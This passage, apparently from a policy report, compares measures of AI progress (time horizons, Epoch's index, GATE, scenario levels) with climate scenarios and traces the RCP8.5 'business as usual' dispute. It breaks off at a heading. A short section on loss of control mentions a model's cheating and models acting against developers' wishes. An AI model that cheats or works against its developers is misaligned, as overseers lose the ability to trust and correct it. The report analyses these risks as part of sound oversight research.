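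The most serious problem is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unclear goals. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons there are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The benchmark horizon is an extrapolation from index scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, in which case a single horizon would describe only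 one kind of work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or index score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three together from published results, then fixes the scale by assigning scores to two older models, 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

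Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A scenario set might use half that rate, the same rate and double it, which would raise the best score from 174 to 188, 202 and 230 respectively after two years. The table uses the formula to convert these scores into expected scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of about 0.08.

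| Growth in points a year | Index score in November 2028 | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 91% |
| 7 | 188 | 97% |
| 14 | 202 | 99% |
| 28 | 230 | 99.9% |

The three futures have very different index scores but would look nearly the same on this benchmark. Telling them apart will take harder benchmarks, many of which nobody has written yet. The scale also doesn't show what a model at 230 could do, and Epoch AI itself calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". For a rough sense of the distance, the gap between 174 and 230 is almost three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

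The 28-point case is plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's own version of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) cites a trend of 29 points a year on that version. It includes private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference entry on the group. Two organisations can therefore use the same formula and get different numbers for the same model, whereas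 careful users of the forcing formula would get the same number.

A single score also hides differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high score does not yet mean that a model would make a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two that lead the index, met the group's standard for an employee.

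### Automated tasks and economic growth

The share of work tasks that AI performs is closer to what most people want to know. Researchers compute it by listing the tasks that make up jobs, weighting them by hours or wages, and deciding which ones AI can do or is already doing. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the leading model's output at least as good as a human's 47.6% of the time. Newer models probably do better. But the benchmark doesn't measure the share of work automated, because its tasks came with precise instructions and employers still have to decide whether to use AI.

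Economists who start from lists of tasks reach very different conclusions about AI's effect on productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of their estimates. One is that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Daron Acemoglu's is about 0.07 points, because he judges most of the exposed tasks to be low in value or not yet reliably automatable. The list of tasks also changes, since people find new things to do as machines take over some work. The share of tasks that is automated could therefore stay flat even as AI does more.

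Economic growth has a long statistical record and agreed rules of calculation. Karger and colleagues report that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the United States economy to grow 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The weakness of growth as a measure is that it is downstream of AI and also responds to wars, interest rates and ageing. Karger and colleagues find the effect of AI still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Naming AI scenarios after growth rates would be like naming climate scenarios after crop yields, which are among the outcomes the scenarios are meant to help people study.

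### From compute to output in GATE

GATE connects these quantities in one calculation. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model, the term used in climate research. The model converts investment in chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software into effective compute, allowing for the extra cost of expanding production quickly. It then divides the compute between training new models and running existing ones.

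The next module turns effective compute into automation. As compute for training and running AI grows, AI can do a larger share of work tasks, and more "digital workers" become available for each automated task. Users choose between two extreme assumptions, that displaced workers all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the labour force permanently.

The last module combines human labour, AI labour and capital to calculate economic output. Tasks that still need people can limit output, as can a fixed resource such as land. Some of the output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the present value of people's consumption.

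The step from compute to automation is the closest counterpart to the forcing formula, but it does not rest on established physics. Users set the amount of effective compute that full automation would require. Two economists who enter the same investment can get very different futures if they set this amount differently. An optional part of the model lets investors be unsure about the amount too, and learn as AI develops.

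GATE also leaves out the quality and availability of training data, technical progress unrelated to AI, and competition between companies, and it treats the set of work tasks as fixed. Scenario writers can still use it to check whether a given combination of compute, automation and growth is consistent, but not to find out which combination to expect.

### Levels of progress in words

Two publications from 2026 define levels of AI progress mainly by what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues offer four scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

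- In Progress Stalls, AI stays at about its 2025 level. It can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it makes unreliable statements and needs detailed prompting and review.
- In Progress Slows, it handles well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days, and humans review the important decisions.
- In Progress Continues, it can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with only high-level direction. It still learns poorly from experience.
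- In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own, while robots still mostly lag behind.

Each description has underlying scores from 1 to 5 on nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Separate scores allow for uneven progress, as in the paper's variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", in which some abilities advance without the others. The paper uses information up to October 2025, and models have since surpassed its lowest scenario. Epoch AI's index is scaled so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, which is 24 points below the November 2026 record.

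Karger and colleagues describe three scenarios for AI in 2030, covering research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and does years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human does today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and people may be slow to adopt it.

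The study presented these levels to academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records, and the general public. On average, the economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%. Yet the median forecast in every group, taking all possibilities into account, was that the American economy would grow by only 2.5% a year. The economists pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the gradual effects of earlier technologies.

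Under the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and experts overall forecast about 4%. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half the fall, or about 10 million jobs. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar growth and inequality before. The forecasts varied much more when forecasters assumed the rapid scenario than when they did not.

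Karger and colleagues found that experts make different long-run forecasts mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Experts who agreed on a level of capability would therefore still disagree about most of the consequences.

### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

Of the five numbers, growth and the share of tasks automated are the most relevant to jobs, but neither determines what happens to workers. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. In GATE, whether displaced workers find other tasks is an assumption. Even direct evidence on employment can be ambiguous. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations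 most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but no link to whether firms had adopted AI. Compute and index scores are less directly related to what happens to workers, and a long time horizon on software tasks is little evidence about nursing.

Misuse depends on the cheapest model that can do the harm, and on who can get it. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The record index score would not have revealed that risk. The danger also depends on safeguards, so it can differ between models with identical training compute. According to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards,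 and only approved organisations can use Mythos. Compute still helps regulators identify the developers most likely to reach a dangerous ability first, even though others will reach it more cheaply later.

Loss of control depends partly on ability. A model that can do long research projects alone has more opportunity to act against its developers' wishes, so time horizons are relevant. METR judged from test results and information from Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. But control also depends on what a model tends to do and how well people supervise it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is evidence about tendency, which none of the five measures includes. Growth and automation would be especially poor warnings, because a company could lose control of a model before selling it.

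### One measure, several or none

The argument for a single measure is practical. If everyone agreed on three levels of an index, economists, security researchers and labour-market specialists could start work at once, as climate modellers and social scientists did with forcing. Their results would be comparable, and any disagreement could only be about effects. Karger and colleagues found that most disagreement was about effects, so a common level of capability would at least isolate it. Epoch AI's index is the best candidate because it covers many kinds of test and can track progress after older benchmarks become too easy.

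But besides isolating disagreement, forcing let climate modellers compute a temperature, whereas researchers have no accepted causal model linking an index score to unemployment or a cyberattack. A single number also cannot represent the changes that matter most, because they happen separately. Over two years, the best score might rise by 28 points while the cost of matching today's best score falls 169-fold. The first change matters more for loss of control and the second for misuse.

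A short panel of measures would handle this better. It could include the best index score, the cost of running a model at a fixed score, the total computing capacity available for AI, and the share of work tasks that employers have handed over to AI. Tests of how models behave when they have a chance to cheat could accompany the panel. But three levels for each of the four measures would give 81 possible scenarios, so someone would have to choose a few. A model such as GATE could rule out some that make no economic sense. Users may also ignore all but one of the measures, much as many climate researchers ran only IS92a.

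Some scenario writers may prefer not to use a common number. The 2026 climate set has plain names such as High and Medium, and Karger and colleagues obtained detailed forecasts from descriptions alone. A test such as whether a robot can unload a dishwasher is easy to understand, and its meaning will not change as algorithms improve. But each description covers several abilities. Karger and colleagues told respondents that AI might progress slowly in some areas and rapidly in others, and then asked them to pick the scenario that fitted best overall. Some tests will also be hard to judge. One test in the rapid scenario is whether a model can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and people will find it hard to agree on that in 2030.

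The panel is the strongest option, provided that each scenario also describes in words what AI can do. The numbers would let researchers check which scenario the world is following, and the descriptions would still make sense if a benchmark fell out of use. Each number would need a date and a version. Epoch AI recalculates its index as new results come in, so a score of 202 may mean something slightly different in 2028 than in 2026.

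## How the highest emissions pathway came to be called business as usual

Radiative forcing gave climate researchers a common measure for scenarios, but a forcing level doesn't show how likely a scenario is. During the 2010s many researchers and journalists treated RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs, as what would happen unless governments acted on climate change. The modellers who produced it had meant it as a high-end case but had also called it "business as usual" in print.

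### How modellers built RCP8.5

RCP8.5 came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Riahi, Rao and colleagues describe it in *RCP 8.5* (2011). They began with a revised version of A2, the fragmented world in the IPCC's 2000 set, and lowered its population in 2100 from 15 billion to 12 billion. Incomes grow slowly, and poor countries do little catching up. Output per head reaches about $20,000 in 2100 (in 2005 dollars), well below the median of published scenarios. World output is about $250 trillion, in the middle of the published range, because the large population makes up for the low incomes.

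The team put these figures into MESSAGE, a model that divides the world into 11 regions and searches for the cheapest energy system that meets demand. They assumed that the energy needed per dollar of output would fall by 0.5% a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. Over a century, that reduces energy per dollar by 39%, compared with 63% at the historical rate. An economy of a given size in 2100 would therefore need about two-thirds more energy than if the historical trend had continued.

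The modellers also assumed slow progress in clean technology. The cost of renewables falls by less than 10% each time installed capacity doubles, so fossil fuels stay cheaper. Easily accessible oil and gas become scarce, and their prices roughly double by mid-century. Countries trade little energy and prefer their own fuels, which for many means coal. Under these assumptions, coal use in the model rises almost tenfold by 2100, partly to make liquid fuel for transport. Energy demand nearly triples, and annual greenhouse gas emissions triple to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

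Riahi and colleagues assumed no climate policy in RCP8.5, but they did assume that governments would carry out existing and planned air pollution laws and tighten them as incomes rose. In the scenario, sulphur dioxide emissions fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030, while carbon dioxide emissions rise.

RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011), the overview of all four pathways, mentions about 40 other scenarios with similar forcing. But most no-policy scenarios ended the century with annual emissions of 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon, close to RCP6. The percentile can't be read as a 10% chance of something worse, because research teams don't sample futures at random and one team can publish many variants of a single model run.

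High emissions seemed less far-fetched when RCP8.5 first appeared than they do now. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* notes that global emissions had risen 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and electric vehicles hardly existed.

### How the label spread

The phrase "business as usual" had been in use since 1990, when IPCC scientists applied it to the highest scenario in their first set. Jesse Ausubel, who reviewed the IPCC's report, called the scenario "Brezhnevite" and later described it as "a scenario of technical regression", according to *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke 2026). He objected that the world had been emitting less and less carbon per unit of energy for over a century, and the scenario reversed this trend. In the 1990s, users of the scenarios moved the label to IS92a, which was nearer the middle of its set.

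In 2011, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario" and, elsewhere in the same paper, "a relatively conservative business as usual case". An overview by van Vuuren and colleagues in the same journal issue warned that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the pathways. The two papers are compatible if "business as usual" refers to the whole class of no-policy scenarios, of which RCP8.5 was a high member. Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that Riahi did mean it that way and said of the wording, "I wished I would have been clearer."

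By 2014 the IPCC was more careful, and its synthesis report gave a range, from RCP6 to RCP8.5, for a world without additional efforts to cut emissions. But Hausfather reports that hundreds of papers published after that assessment called RCP8.5 the "business as usual" outcome. In November 2017 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described it as the IPCC scenario "most often characterized as 'business-as-usual'" (Pielke (2017), in *Roger Pielke Jr.: the politics of unlikely climate scenarios*).

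Journalists picked up the phrase from the studies. In 2020, Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* called RCP8.5 the "worst-case scenario" and, in the next sentence, a glimpse of a "business as usual" world. A Scientific American article that year explained that the label had come to mean "the outcome the world will experience if current conditions are allowed to continue", with no future climate policy.

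### Three meanings in one phrase

The Scientific American sentence contains three separate claims: that RCP8.5 describes a world without climate policy, that it continues present trends, and that it will probably happen.

RCP8.5 was indeed the only one of the four pathways whose underlying model run left out climate policy. But it was only one of many possible outcomes without such policy. The no-policy versions of the later SSPs range from 5.0 to 8.5 watts per square metre of radiative forcing in 2100, and the middle-of-the-road SSP2 reaches about 6.5. Researchers also could not measure the effect of policy by comparing RCP8.5 with another RCP, because the pathways made different assumptions about society.

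RCP8.5 continues some trends and breaks others. Population and fossil fuel use keep growing, but energy efficiency improves at half its historical rate. Carbon emitted per unit of energy stays roughly constant, although Pielke calculates that it fell by 0.4% a year between 1900 and 2024. RCP8.5 also leaves out climate laws already in force, which a true continuation of the present would have kept.

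Nobody had shown that RCP8.5 was the most likely future, and the available estimates suggest that it wasn't. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures. He also cites a study, co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus, that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100 at 35%, or odds of almost two to one against. The two figures measure different things, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about emissions 80 years ahead.

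Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2011 overview, gave Hausfather a statistical reason to expect emissions below the highest pathway. Emissions depend on uncertain factors such as population, income, efficiency and the choice of fuel. The total is very high only if several of these push it up together, whereas many combinations give a total near the middle. If heavy coal use and rapid population growth each had a one-in-five chance and were unrelated, both would occur in only one future in 25. The argument is weaker if the factors are linked, as they are in the storyline behind RCP8.5, where slow development leads to both large families and inefficient energy use.

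### The case against the label

Critics of the highest emissions pathway first challenged its assumptions about coal. Studies of future energy had long relied on the reserve-to-production ratio, the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of mining. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) explain in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* that ratios of 300 years or more had led modellers to treat coal as "a virtually unlimited backstop supply". Models therefore replaced oil and gas with coal when they ran short.

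A ratio of 300 years assumes that mining doesn't grow. If coal use rises smoothly to ten times its starting level over a century, as it roughly does in RCP8.5, the total burned equals about 390 years of mining at the starting rate, which is more than even the older estimates of reserves. BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) reports the finding that those estimates included all the coal geologists had identified, whether or not anyone could dig it out. Estimates of the recoverable amount have fallen by two-thirds since the 1990s, according to Resilience's *Coal Is a Dinosaur and so is the Growth Economy* (2017).

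Estimates of recoverable coal fell after 1990 even though hard coal prices doubled. This weakens the usual reply to doubts about coal supply, which is that coal too expensive to mine today may be worth mining once other fuels become expensive. Riahi and colleagues had acknowledged that their scenario went well beyond presently extractable reserves of oil and gas. The falling estimates don't prove that coal would run out under RCP8.5, but they do make a tenfold increase in coal use a poor default assumption.

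In December 2017, *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017) went further, concluding in a passage Pielke quotes that RCP8.5 no longer offered "physically relevant information" to justify its continued emphasis in scientific studies. The evidence on coal undermines the emissions path, but it doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a climate model's response to a given concentration of carbon dioxide is just as valid regardless of how much coal can be mined.

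Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the argument to a much wider audience in January 2020 with a comment in *Nature*, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They wrote that RCP8.5 had been intended "to explore an unlikely high-risk future", and that falling clean energy costs and new climate policies had since made it less likely. They estimated warming by 2100 at about 3 °C under current policies, compared with nearly 5 °C in RCP8.5. Hausfather told E&E News that the world still had "a huge lift" to stay below 2 °C.

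The climate scientist Michael Mann published a rebuttal, *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), on the day the comment appeared. He linked the comment to an earlier essay by Hausfather, which a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece had used while dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts. That use is a reason to explain the correction carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the correction is right.

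A 2020 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, accepted dropping the term, as the latest IPCC report had suggested, but called the change "just not very substantive". That is fair for a study of how clouds respond to carbon dioxide, which would need edits to only a sentence or two, but wrong for a study of what climate policy achieves. A policy that holds warming to 2 °C avoids 3 °C of warming if the baseline is 5 °C, but only 1 °C if the baseline is 3 °C. The higher baseline triples the policy's apparent benefit. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi similarly argued that high baselines had influenced the social cost of carbon, the dollar figure that governments put on the damage from each tonne emitted.

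### The match with past emissions

The most direct defence came in August 2020, when Christopher Schwalm and colleagues published *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, which compared the pathways with total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005. According to TABLE, a discussion platform on food systems, of the four RCPs, RCP8.5 best matched the total for 2005 to 2020. It was also the best match for projected emissions to mid-century, under both existing policies and policies that governments had announced but not yet carried out.

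The match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100. The pathways start from the same point and separate slowly, so their forcing hardly differs before the mid-2030s. A running total of emissions is also slow to show a change in trend. If emissions stay flat on one path and grow by 1% a year on another, their totals differ by less than a tenth after 15 years, but after 95 years annual emissions on the growing path are more than two and a half times as high. Between 2005 and 2020, the period that Schwalm and colleagues could check, the world emitted around 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 8% of the 7,300 billion tonnes emitted over the century in RCP8.5.

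The claim about 2050 matters more, but it depends on projections of what current policies will do. Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP8.5 was a problematic guide even to near-term emissions. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, reviewed the exchange and also pointed to the International Energy Agency's projections as a more plausible path. When Hausfather wrote in 2019, coal use was slightly below its 2014 level. It has since risen above that level, but RCP8.5 assumes that the world will burn about 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as it did in 2019.

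Schwalm and colleagues have a point about planning that ends around mid-century. An engineer designing a culvert to last until 2045 can reasonably use RCP8.5, because the middle and upper pathways all give similar rainfall figures for that period. But the comparison doesn't show that RCP8.5 is a good guide to the second half of the century, when most of its coal use and warming occur.

### Feedbacks and a sensitive climate

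Another defence is that lower emissions could still produce RCP8.5's level of warming. As the planet warms, thawing permafrost and stressed forests may add carbon to the air, and the RCPs' fixed concentrations largely left out the uncertainty about this. Hausfather reports that when researchers gave climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 and had them calculate the concentrations, the models on average produced carbon dioxide levels 44 parts per million higher and forcing of 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5.

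That effect is real but small compared with the distance between pathways. Going from 6 to 8.5 watts per square metre takes about 510 parts per million of CO2-equivalent, more than ten times the average extra amount in those runs. Some models simulate stronger feedbacks than the average, and all of the models may underestimate permafrost thaw. Even so, feedbacks of roughly this size could not raise a typical no-policy scenario to RCP8.5.

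Van Vuuren's stronger argument was that a more sensitive climate could reach the same temperatures with less forcing. If warming is proportional to forcing, a climate about 40% more sensitive than average would warm as much at 6 watts per square metre as an average model does at 8.5. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, so in this more sensitive climate doubling would cause about 4.2 °C of warming. That is just above the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and inside its very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. A planner would therefore be wrong to ignore the temperatures in RCP8.5 because its coal assumptions are implausible.

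But a high-warming outcome that depends on unexpectedly strong climate feedbacks is still not business as usual. Using high emissions to stand in for those feedbacks also double counts them, because some models that run RCP8.5 are already highly sensitive. The emission-driven runs planned for CMIP7 deal with the carbon cycle more directly.

### A strong signal

Climate modellers have their own reason for liking high scenarios. The weather in any simulation varies naturally from year to year, which can hide the effect of greenhouse gases, and more warming makes that effect easier to see. Averaging several runs also helps, but the remaining noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A scenario with twice the warming therefore gives as clear a result as four times as many runs of the milder one. This saves a lot of computing time, since each run can take months on a supercomputer.

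Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, gives an example from the IPCC's sixth assessment, which described the climate at fixed levels of warming, such as 2, 3 or 4 °C, by averaging the models that reached each level. Enough models reached 3 and 4 °C only under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Researchers can use the scenario this way without believing it will happen, because a map of rainfall at 3 °C of warming is useful whether the world reaches that level in 2070, in 2110 or never.

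Schmidt's other example is less convincing. Ice sheet modellers used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 to bracket the possibilities, and even under RCP8.5, none of their models melted Greenland's ice as fast as observed. Schmidt suggests that when ice models respond too weakly, more forcing than expected might give a more likely result. That would happen only if the two errors cancelled out, which nobody can check in advance for 2100, and the timing and location of the melting could still be wrong.

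Critics of the label mostly accept that high scenarios have scientific uses. Replying beneath Schmidt's post, Pielke wrote that there are "plenty of legitimate scientific uses for exploratory, extreme scenarios". The problem arises when someone presents a result from a high scenario as what will happen by 2080, without saying that it depends on the scenario's assumptions.

### The value of studying bad outcomes

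High scenarios also matter to people who prepare for disasters. Suppose a city faces one unit of flood damage in an ordinary future and 20 units in a very hot one, and the hot future has a 5% chance. The expected damage is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.95 units. A city that studied only the ordinary future would miss more than half of that, because the hot future contributes one full unit.

In the same calculation, a city that mistakes the hot future for the expected one will plan for 20 units of damage, about ten times the true expected damage. It may build walls it doesn't need or decide the situation is hopeless. The worst case is useful to the city only if its planners know it is the worst case and have some idea of how likely it is. Van Vuuren, who defends keeping a high scenario, told Hausfather that users should be told clearly that RCP8.5 is a high-end scenario.

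### Why the error lasted

The four RCPs had no middle pathway for users to mistake for the best guess, but users had another reason to single out RCP8.5. Impact studies usually compare a world with climate policy to a world without it, and RCP8.5 was the only pathway labelled as having no climate policy. A hydrologist who wanted to know what would happen to a river if governments did nothing had no other RCP to use. It was easy to go from treating RCP8.5 as the only no-policy pathway to treating it as what would happen without policy. It was even easier to then treat it as what we should expect, because governments had so far done little.

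The RCPs were meant to be a stopgap until the SSPs, which offer a range of no-policy worlds, were ready. By then, many studies had used RCP8.5. Researchers had good reasons to keep using it, since their results would be comparable with earlier ones and the climate data were ready to download. Each paper that called it "business as usual" also gave later authors a source to cite for the phrase. Peters told Hausfather in 2019 that only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" still understood why the RCPs and SSPs had been developed.

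In *Distorting the view of our climate future* (2021), Pielke and Justin Ritchie attributed the persistent misuse to several causes, including the competing demands of different disciplines and the unforeseen consequences of the temporary approach. They also argued that research practice had made careless use normal, and that the IPCC had become too closely involved in coordinating the literature it was supposed to assess. They were pessimistic about reform because so much published work already depended on the scenarios.

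Schmidt rejects much of the criticism of RCP8.5 but describes a similar problem among users. Consultants and banks have treated the sixth-round projections "as if they were real predictions", and people planning for adaptation have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely one. He thinks slow updates make this worse, since updating the pathways seems to take a decade when annual updates should be possible with enough funding. In the decade after 2011, solar and wind power became much cheaper and governments adopted new climate policies, but impact researchers kept using a pathway that included neither change.

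## The removal of the highest pathway in 2026 and the political reaction

The seven scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues published on 7 April 2026 include no equivalent of RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. According to Hausfather, the new set implies warming of 1.6 to 3.3 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C for the previous set. These figures are provisional because, when Hausfather published them in September, modelling groups had only just begun to run the new scenarios through Earth system models.

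### The seven scenarios

The scenarios differ mainly in what governments do about climate change. Several reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, meaning people remove as much of the gas from the air as they emit.

- In High, governments weaken or abandon their climate policies, interest in fossil fuels revives and clean technology develops slowly. The world warms by 3.3 °C by 2100.
- High-to-Low has roughly the same emissions as High until mid-century. Governments then cut them steeply and reach net zero by 2100, so researchers can study what happens when strong policy comes very late.
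- Medium keeps the policies that governments were actually carrying out in 2025 and adds none. It ignores pledges that have no policy behind them. Warming passes 2 °C around 2050 and reaches 2.9 °C in 2100.
- In Medium-to-Low, governments strengthen their policies after a delay and reach net zero around 2100. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, gives a preliminary figure of 2.3 °C.
- In Low, countries roughly meet their pledges for 2030 and reach net zero around 2070. The design aims for at least a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C throughout.
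- In Very Low, emissions fall as fast as Van Vuuren and colleagues consider plausible, partly because people change how they eat and travel. Warming peaks at about 1.8 °C and falls back close to 1.5 °C by 2100.
- Low-to-Negative allows warming to go further past 1.5 °C than Very Low does, and then relies on removing far more carbon dioxide to bring it down.

The highest scenarios in the three previous IPCC assessment cycles all produced about 4.6 to 4.9 °C of warming, so the top of the range has fallen for the first time in four generations of scenarios. Pielke puts total fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions to 2100 at 3,438 billion tonnes in High, compared with 7,380 billion in SSP5-8.5. The final figure for High is about a fifth lower than the placeholder figure of 4,349 billion tonnes in the April paper.

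The bottom of the range has risen slightly because emissions have not fallen as the old low scenarios assumed. The new low scenarios also depend on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide, totalling 655 billion tonnes by 2150 in Very Low and 2,360 billion in Low-to-Negative. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1,460 billion tonnes can prudently be stored underground. Forests could hold some of the rest, but the lower scenarios also stretch plausibility, and they have attracted much less criticism than the high ones.

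### The test of plausibility

Van Vuuren and colleagues wanted High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low to be "as low as plausible", with each still having a more than negligible likelihood. They give no probabilities, but they expect people to consider these two scenarios less likely than the ones in between. They also acknowledge that the future could fall outside the range.

They don't say how small a likelihood must be to count as negligible. Energy experts had given RCP8.5 a 5% chance if there were no climate policy. An investor might ignore a risk of that size, but an engineer designing a dam would not.

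Their judgement is also conditional, because the new scenarios, like the SSPs, leave out damage from climate change. In the High scenario, fossil fuel use therefore continues through 3 °C of warming without any economic harm from that warming.

Van Vuuren and colleagues make their case against the old top scenario in one sentence. They write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They don't mention the coal supply in that sentence, although they cite the 2017 paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi that questioned it elsewhere. Pielke has written that the new paper also found SSP3-7.0 implausible, but the sentence names only SSP5-8.5.

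The set also lacks a no-policy baseline, because High starts from a world with climate policies and then removes them. Medium is a current-policy baseline, but Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the most likely future, and it projects more warming than some other current-policy projections. Gavin Schmidt defends the change by arguing that governments have already acted on climate change, so "business" is no longer "usual". But researchers cannot use the new set to measure what existing policies have achieved, because no scenario shows a world that never had them.

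### The 2025 executive order

American conservatives attacked RCP8.5 well before the new scenarios appeared. In 2018 the White House dismissed a federal climate report partly because it used the pathway, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is ‘implausible’* (2026). Project 2025, a conservative policy plan for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using scenarios based on RCP8.5.

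President Trump took up the complaint in *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order he signed on 23 May 2025. The order gives RCP8.5 as an example of federal agencies using science in a "highly misleading manner". It describes the pathway as a worst case in which coal use exceeds what people could recover, and notes that scientists have warned against presenting it as likely. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), adds that agencies had used RCP8.5 to justify policies that hamper the American energy industry.

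The order's description of RCP8.5 is largely accurate and close to what Hausfather and Peters had written in 2020. Its example of misuse is weaker, because it faults agencies for using the pathway to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is reasonable if the scenario is labeled honestly. Michael Liebreich, who founded the research firm New Energy Finance and supports urgent climate action, gives a better example in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*. He objects that the US National Climate Assessment estimated the benefits of climate policy by comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5. The scenarios behind those pathways have populations of 12.3 billion and 8.7 billion in 2100, and climate policy does not explain the difference.

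The order also allows agencies to rely on "highly unlikely" scenarios only when the law requires it or the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action. A study of extreme floods could qualify under the second exception, but officials who dislike the results could easily decide that it doesn't.

### President Trump's post and the corrections

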